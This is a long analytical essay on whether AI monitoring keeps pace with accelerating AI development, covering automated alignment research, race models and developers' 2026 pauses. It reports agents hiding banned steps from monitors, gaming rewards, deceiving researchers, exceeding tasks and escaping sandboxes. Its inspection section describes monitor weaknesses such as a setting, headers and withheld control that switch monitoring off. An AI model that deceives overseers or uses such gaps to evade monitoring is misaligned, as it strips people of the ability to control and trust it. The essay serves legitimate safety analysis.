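The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its September 2026 figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A lag on this index is a difference in points rather than a ratio, so a monitor built on a six-month-old model would be about 7 points behind. That is roughly two fifths of the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out flaws in both measures,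 and a point on the index doesn't correspond to any particular skill.

No comparable public series seems to exist for monitors. Producing one would require repeating a test with unseen attacks, at a constant false-alarm rate, on each new generation of monitors and models. OpenAI's monitorability tests come fairly close, but they mostly measure how readable each new model is and provide little evidence of how fast monitors are improving. So people who claim that monitoring is or isn't keeping up have a growth rate for AI development but not for monitoring.

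### Why AI may help development more than monitoring

AI speeds up research most where it can find out quickly whether an idea worked. Capabilities research often allows this, because developers can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and try again. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. They argue that alignment research contains more of the fuzzy kind. Researchers want to know whether a model will do harm once it is in use, but they can't safely find out by letting it try. They have to run substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results mean.

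A reader commenting on LessWrong extended the argument of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith. The reader concluded that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment research. The reader argued that people can ultimately measure capability by revenue, or even by the world's production of chips and electricity, but can measure alignment only by their own fallible judgement. The reader added that a developer can try again after a failed capability experiment, but may not be able to after a failure of alignment.

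AI will probably speed up the tuning of monitors more than it speeds up finding out whether the tuning helped. A developer can plant 500 attacks in a week of ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor flags, and an AI system can then work overnight on raising that count. But the planted attacks are a substitute for real ones, and a monitor can get better at spotting them by learning the style of whoever wrote them. Real attacks that the monitor misses are harder to learn from, because the developer usually doesn't know about them.

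This difference could matter a great deal. If AI does a share s of the work in some field ten times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/10).

Monitoring research could more than double its speed and still leave the model inside the monitor further behind the newest system. Suppose that s is 90% for AI development and 60% for monitoring research, two shares invented for illustration. Development then goes 5.3 times faster and monitoring research 2.2 times faster. If the doubling time was four months and the lag was six, the doubling time falls to about 23 days and the lag to 2.8 months. The newest system is then about 12 times as capable as the model inside the monitor, up from 2.8 times.

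Pachocki expects something similar. His *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, tracks progress by log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76.

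Pachocki thinks research on AI itself could change just as suddenly. The field has often missed simple ideas for years, and he says that as soon as 2027 AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. He expects AI to help a good deal with monitoring too, but probably not enough for developers to safely use all of the acceleration in AI research.

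AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which weakens the comparison between them, as Pachocki partly admits. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, while an idea for training a large model may need weeks on thousands of chips. His forecast for monitoring also rests on judgement rather than measurements. Still, he sees more of the unreleased work than almost anyone, and monitors could have a problem even if he is wrong about an avalanche.

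Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities once models reach a score of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he says he doesn't know what they will be or whether OpenAI is testing for them. A developer can therefore know that a much stronger model is coming without knowing what its monitor should look for. This is one reason he wants developers to agree on limits.

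### What automated researchers have managed so far

The best evidence that safety research can also speed up comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, reward hacking, leaks of private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth).

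Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier research, propose a way of training the model, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. It would then train the model for about half an hour on a single chip and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could build on each other's results, but they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

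Each failure had three to five tests, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so an agent gained nothing by fixing the behaviour in only some of the tests. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

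For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model on an extra test the agents had never seen. Their methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. But the agents reduced these failures without eliminating them. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed less than a third of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each person up to eight hours. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants received $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

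Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the people and the agents was unfair. The people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. A first attempt also helps a lot with the second. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can buy a lot of competent trial and error very cheaply if it already has a good test.

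A smaller experiment is closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only a little of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one, but these two models were only 2 points apart on Epoch's index, less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

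The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. In a few cases, an agent tried to hide a banned step from the monitor that approved its code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers excluded all 39. But Opus 4.8 also judged which suspected cases were real, so the count leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 can't recognise.

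None of these agents built a monitor. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could search for better monitoring methods in the same way, using existing sabotage benchmarks. This seems likely to work at least for familiar attacks, but it would be harder for the failures that matter most. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each test takes half an hour. Some failures, however, may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, so each test would take days too. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, even with automated researchers.

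### When AI builds the monitors of AI

If one AI designs the monitor for another, people need some reason to trust the design. If the reason is that a third AI approved it, they need a reason to trust that one as well. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, who have worked on safety research at AISI, describe four levels of automation, and the circle gets tighter at each. For a monitor, the levels would look like this:

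1. People design the monitor, and AI fills in details such as writing practice attacks.
2. AI designs the monitor, and people judge it by its results on tests that they understand.
3. AI designs the monitor and perhaps new kinds of test, and people also check the reasoning that says it should work.
4. People trust the AI to know when it is right, and stop checking.

Earlier in 2026, Transformer placed existing tools at level 1. Chen and colleagues' agents have since reached roughly level 2, at least for failures that have good tests.

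Level 2 relies on tests instead of trust in the designer, but Irving, Korbak and Hilton argue that this doesn't really avoid the circle. Somebody still has to explain why a monitor that passes those tests will also work outside them, and that explanation needs to be as good as it would be for a monitor designed by people. Level 3 asks people to follow the AI's reasoning, which gets harder as the reasoning becomes less familiar.

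Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, show how relying on AI agents for safety research could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage anything. The plan they examine resembles nested oversight, except that each generation of agents also does the research meant to show that the next one is safe. Developers train these agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be the ones people don't notice. The next generation can then inherit them. There are already mild examples of poor self-checking. According to Transformer, users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems in its work that it hadn't mentioned but identified immediately when they asked.

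Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how developers combine evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and gives it three safety tests. A safe model always passes, and a dangerous one has a 10% chance of passing each test. If the model passes all three and the tests are independent, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 in 4,000. If the tests share a flaw, so that a dangerous model that passes one passes them all, the chance is still about 1 in 41. Every individual result is correct in both cases. A shared flaw is quite likely when the same AI has written all three tests.

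Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that AI could first do the safety research that can be checked by experiment or formal proof, then help make the rest checkable. He also points out that other sciences have fuzzy tasks, which will slow the automation of capability research too and give companies strong commercial reasons to find a solution. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in safety research, and that the solution may arrive too late.

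Monitoring is better suited to Carlsmith's approach than most safety research is. An AI could write hundreds of short programs that each enforce one rule, such as never sending customer records to an unknown address, and people could check any of them without trusting the AI that wrote it. This wouldn't produce a monitor with good judgement, but fewer decisions would require judgement.

Irving himself is undecided. According to Reed's summary, he told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would survive the move from human-level to superhuman AI. He thought full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, which would leave little time to collect that evidence.

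### Has development already begun to run away?

Monitoring research has more time if AI is speeding up AI development only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, tried to work out how close the field is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone keeps making progress faster without any more people or computing power. It happens in their model if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

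They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort that went into improving them have both roughly tripled each year in recent years. They put the last term at about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. The middle term then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

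The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

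The margin is less comfortable than it looks. The 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising, so the latest points may be worth more. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list, but don't use, an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the field would already have passed. On the other hand, OpenAI has reported a hundredfold increase in the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding. If total research effort is growing faster than the model assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

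Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is much more confident. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His main reasons are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement is harder to find than the last, and that there was no sign of progress speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that less than a doubling would be enough. Such a large disagreement mostly reflects how poor the data are.

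Newer evidence has weakened that last reason. METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Both findings can be true, because 80% of a doubling would make development 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, just under twofold. Outsiders can't easily check METR's finding, since it relied on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on private data.

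At OpenAI, automation seems to have mattered less. Pachocki writes that the company's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, mostly because of long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent because of automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Monitors can fall behind even without a self-sustaining loop, because the size of the acceleration matters more to them than its cause. If the pace of development doubles, the doubling time halves, which squares the ratio in the lag formula. A monitor with a six-month lag that was 2.8 times behind would then be 8 times behind. This example doesn't describe Anthropic's monitors, since METR measured Anthropic's pace on a different scale, but it shows why even a doubling is serious.

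Developers might also fail to foresee runaway AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. This can also happen across the whole field when no single developer has reached that point, because developers benefit from each other's improvements. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop through the economy, where better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. A company that looked only at its own figures could therefore overestimate how much time its monitoring team had.

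Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in narrow abilities that a computer can check automatically, such as software development and mathematics. Hacking is one of these abilities, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, and a model can practise thousands of times a day. A monitor has to decide whether somebody had authorised the break-in, and that decision is much harder to score.

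## Why might competing developers let monitoring fall behind?

Even a developer that knows how to build an adequate monitor may not have it ready in time. Monitoring takes money, computing power and staff that the developer could put into its next model, as its rivals may be doing.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, though the amount varies a lot between kinds of work. Better engineering can reduce this extra computing, as it did for Anthropic's output filter.

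Neither company seems to have published how much monitoring slows its agents. If a monitor holds every action for three seconds, and the agent would otherwise act every 30 seconds, each task takes 10% longer. OpenAI avoids most of that delay by reviewing actions afterwards, but it finds out about harm later.

False alarms take up staff time and can stop expensive work. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, every hour of an unnecessary pause wastes $200,000. Staff can avoid such costs by dismissing alarms too readily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), which left flawed environments in use for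 longer.

Delay may hurt a competing developer most. OpenAI says its new security standards, which go beyond monitoring, have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. At the four-month doubling time used in the previous section, a rival gains about 8% on a developer that pauses for two weeks (2^(14/122) ≈ 1.08). Ten such pauses would more than double the rival's relative ability.

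A developer may also have to give up an efficient design, such as the looped transformer, because it could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Without that design, the developer may need a slower or more expensive model to get the same results, although nobody has published an estimate of the difference.

The developer pays all of these costs, while much of the harm that monitoring prevents would fall on other people. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with a break-in that OpenAI's monitors might have caught if OpenAI had switched them on. So a developer would have some reason to spend too little on monitoring even if it had no rivals.

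### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how rivalry could make this worse, using a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

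A team's enmity, e, determines how much it minds losing. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − D and win, which is worth about s − D. Overtaking pays if

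s − D > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > D/e.

The leader therefore loses the race if its safety level goes above D/e, its lead divided by the enmity. If D/e is more than 1, it can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 0.6. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6 instead, its rival would overtake, because its payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking and 0.3 from accepting defeat. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the chance of disaster rises to 0.8.

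| Leader's advantage, D | Chance of disaster at e = 0.25 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about safety precautions in general, so treating monitoring as part of the safety level is an interpretation. It fits fairly well, because monitoring uses resources and makes a disaster less likely. But a monitor can also help a developer find faults that would have made its AI system worse, and the paper's model doesn't include that benefit.

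### When more information makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if the teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Then they looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own safety level, under three conditions:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all n teams choose s = µ/(en).
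- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = D/e, as in the worked case.

Each formula's value is capped at 1. The first formula comes from weighing the effects of a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's victory. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when se/µ = 1/n.

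Putting numbers into the formulas for the total risk gives the following chances of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that knows nothing chooses a moderate safety level, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its safety level sharply. Whether private or public knowledge is the next safest depends on enmity. Public knowledge is safer in the second row, where the teams mind losing less.

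AI developers publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, so they know a lot about each other's released models but much less about unreleased ones. Political scientists and economists have studied information in technology races, including Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who looked at international races. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead examine information about whether a rival has stopped.

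In one model, each of two firms keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. But the more advanced firm's progress brings a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. If the risk rises to 4%, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because otherwise it gives up the added profits and still faces the risk.

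If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain, but never earlier than a monopolist would. If news of a stop travels too slowly, the firms can get trapped in a race that neither ever leaves, and disaster becomes certain. Faster news removes this trap, but each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks the other is too likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster comes. At moderate levels of trust, getting news faster can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop. Faster news helps again once it is fast enough.

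These results are compatible with the earlier one. A developer may cut its precautions when it learns that a rival is catching up, but may be able to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. If so, it is unfortunate that developers publish so much about what their models can do and so little about how well they monitor those models.

### What the race models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a single winner takes the prize, but in 2026 second place is also very lucrative. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion just as Anthropic prepared to go public. When losing still pays this well, enmity in the model's sense should be low, and the leader can take more safety precautions.

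*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between countries, with a winner's advantage that ranges from 0 to 1. In the model, governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The risk can outweigh the benefit of winning, so a country might support a moratorium out of self-interest. But companies act on their expectations as well as on today's market, so a developer that expects the first company with fully automated AI research to leave everyone else behind may behave as if the winner takes everything.

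The original model also has no regulator. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding one, and a legal minimum safety level, f, is an easy way to do it. A trailing team can then cut its safety only to f, so the leader can stay ahead at a safety level of f + D. In the worked case with enmity of 1, a minimum of 0.7 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 10%.

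That calculation assumes that both teams obey a binding minimum. In practice, developers face much weaker pressure, since the American government's cybersecurity tests are voluntary, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*.

Another comment in the LessWrong discussion is that developers need some kinds of safety to make a system that works in the real world. The story of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, because OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", which a business customer would care about too. But customers use the finished model and never see the monitors used during its training. Competition for customers therefore gives developers more reason to make well-behaved products than to monitor unreleased models.

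The model's race also lasts only one round, so its developers can't learn from near misses. Real developers have had several warnings, and their responses are the best test of the theory so far.

### How a developer can fall behind by accident

Anthropic's experience in early 2026 suggests that a developer can end up with a low safety level without choosing it. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each environment that the automated review flagged, and problems accumulated faster than people could fix them.

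OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and didn't monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that it didn't monitor, although being selective seems like a reasonable way to save computing power.

A company under less pressure might have slowed the production of new environments until the reviewers caught up. Anthropic did roughly that in April. For about a month, it froze all changes to the environments it was using. It also rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. It put the flagged environments back into use only after repairs.

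The April freeze is evidence against the simple explanation that competition makes developers neglect safety, because Anthropic acted months before the public knew of any break-in by its models. But the freeze may have made the product better as well as safer, since a model that practises on broken tasks is likely to be worse at real ones. Anthropic had made a smaller sacrifice in February, when it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards.

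### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic's written policy changed in the direction the race models predict. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to its models' abilities, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the worked case, too, a leader has less room for safety when its lead is small.

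Anthropic's new policy relies more on public disclosure. The company promises a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. It says missing these goals would reflect poorly on it, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also describes them as "no hard commitments".

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers didn't make similar commitments. There is also a serious argument for the change, which is that the world may be worse off if a careful company pauses alone and a careless one overtakes it, since only the winner's safety level counts in the race model. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and none will pause if they all act on it.

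### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI's pauses began immediately after it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused work again in September, after a model in training reached the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause ended on 1 October.

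| What the developer stopped | For how long | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, from July | Varied | Some had resumed by 18 August, while much of the work on Astra was still paused |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
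| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October, with training cut off from the live internet |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Cancelled | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Some weeks at most | Both had resumed by 31 August |
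| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were awaiting review or a better monitor |

The restart date for the largest run comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic hasn't given exact dates for its pauses.

None of these pauses was a complete halt, as the LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out about both companies. The post also suggests that Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning was probably much more expensive than its pause in testing. Dey considered Anthropic's measures narrower than OpenAI's. Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models they had already trained. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in late September while its frontier training was still paused, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026).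 A short pause in training delays future models but has little effect on current sales.

Still, OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents attack its own containment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that frontier training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though OpenAI hasn't specified what those safeguards would be.

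Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger commercial sacrifice. According to Gangwar's account of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was expected to be a major improvement but had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI did not release a replacement for nearly two months.

### Do the pauses refute the race account?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two evenly matched rivals take no precautions at all. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly take some, which refutes the most literal reading of the model. Either the two companies mind losing less than the model assumes, or precautions help them in ways it leaves out.

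The companies behave more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which would each stop if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August and Anthropic followed on 31 August. Each company had just discovered break-ins by its own models, which would explain the two pauses as well as any influence of one on the other.

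Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the company's August pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing means developers take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, cautions that nothing guarantees developers will take that time, and that how long such efforts last depends partly on market pressure.

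That caution seems justified. Apart from the April freeze, the main pauses came after serious incidents, when another failure would have been particularly damaging to the company. Most lasted days or weeks. They show that a developer will give up a little time after a serious incident. Pausing for six months while a rival releases better models is much harder, and no developer has yet faced that choice in public.

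Written policies have been a poor guide to what the companies do. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. The company dropped its pledge to pause in February, then paused some of its training in August. A developer's response to an inadequate monitor is better evidence of whether monitoring is keeping up than its promises are.

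### One clear leader or several close rivals?

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, having a clear leader is safer because a team with a large lead can take precautions and still win. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. The average gap between the top two teams is a third of that maximum when two teams compete, but only a sixth when five do. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the number of competitors and perhaps the enmity between them.

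As an exception, extra teams can make the race in this model safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than cutting corners. When skill has that much weight (µ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. But the result depends on teams not knowing how close their rivals are, and AI developers publish enough for their rivals to tell.

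A developer with a lead can wait, but it doesn't have to. The monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* stops no later than competing firms do, but it continues as long as the extra profit is worth the risk to its own business, and it has no reason to count harm to anyone else. A sole leader would also lose useful warnings from competitors. Anthropic found its models' break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, and without OpenAI it might have kept missing them.

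Both models also treat the trailing developers as harmless, which is probably their most important mistake for monitoring. A company several months behind can still have agents capable of breaking into other people's systems. It may also be the most inclined to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe choices. An idealised experiment can't show how a company's managers would behave, but the result is plausible because a developer that expects to lose has less to protect.

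Having a clear leader would be safer if only the most capable models could do serious harm. If slightly less capable models can too, a large lead may make the leader more careful but several other developers more reckless. The second case fits 2026 better, and no developer has a clear lead anyway. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic may well say something similar about its next model. Developers that wait for a comfortable lead before spending enough on monitoring could wait a long time.

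## Can anyone check the monitoring at every developer, including those that refuse?

Nobody can yet check the monitoring at every developer. Outsiders have examined monitors in detail only at developers that let them in, and those developers controlled much of what the public could read. Laws compel some disclosure, but the main ones don't require developers to run AI monitors. Rival governments can count each other's chips much more easily than they can tell whether the agents running on those chips are monitored. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't monitor the copies that other people run.

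### Developers that invite inspection

In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and explained how it used and monitored AI. METR therefore knows something about Google's monitoring, though nobody seems to have published a test of it. Other developers, such as xAI and DeepSeek, didn't take part.

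Hands-on tests can find faults that a company's own description leaves out. In March, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. Diario TI reports that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, made a monitor much less likely to see the traffic. A bug also left calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts for itself) unreviewed, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of learning about it. Very basic attempts at manipulation also fooled the monitors. METR (2026) judged that none of these faults severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

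METR and Redwood Research found similar weaknesses at OpenAI in the summer. An agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. Two headers (labels attached to a request) switched monitoring off, and the software sending the request could set them. Most of these faults left activity unmonitored, so a more capable monitor would have missed it too.

A three-week test can only examine the system as it is then, and developers change their models and monitors all the time. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who are meant to fill this gap by working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to staff. An embedded evaluator could find out whether a monitor was ready before training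 started, and whether anyone read its alerts outside working hours.

The idea comes from banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic uses this comparison and admits it is imperfect. A big difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator.

Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October, as part of Dario Amodei's wider plan for slowing AI development. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators get less:

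| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public |
| 3 (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

The restriction on sharing architectural details matters for monitoring because designs like GPT-6 Astra's looped transformers could eventually make a model's reasoning unreadable. An evaluator who can't see a model's architecture may notice that its reasoning has become harder to follow but be unable to tell why, or whether the next model's reasoning will be even harder to follow. Anthropic fears that evaluators, who may also work for its competitors, could leak these details, but Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share them when the stakes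 justify it.

Precautions against leaks can also make inspection less useful. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion included having a developer's employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. An employee may be less willing to describe a broken monitor with a colleague listening, and METR has asked for private interviews. If every evaluator sees only one company, comparing developers' monitors by the same standard also becomes harder.

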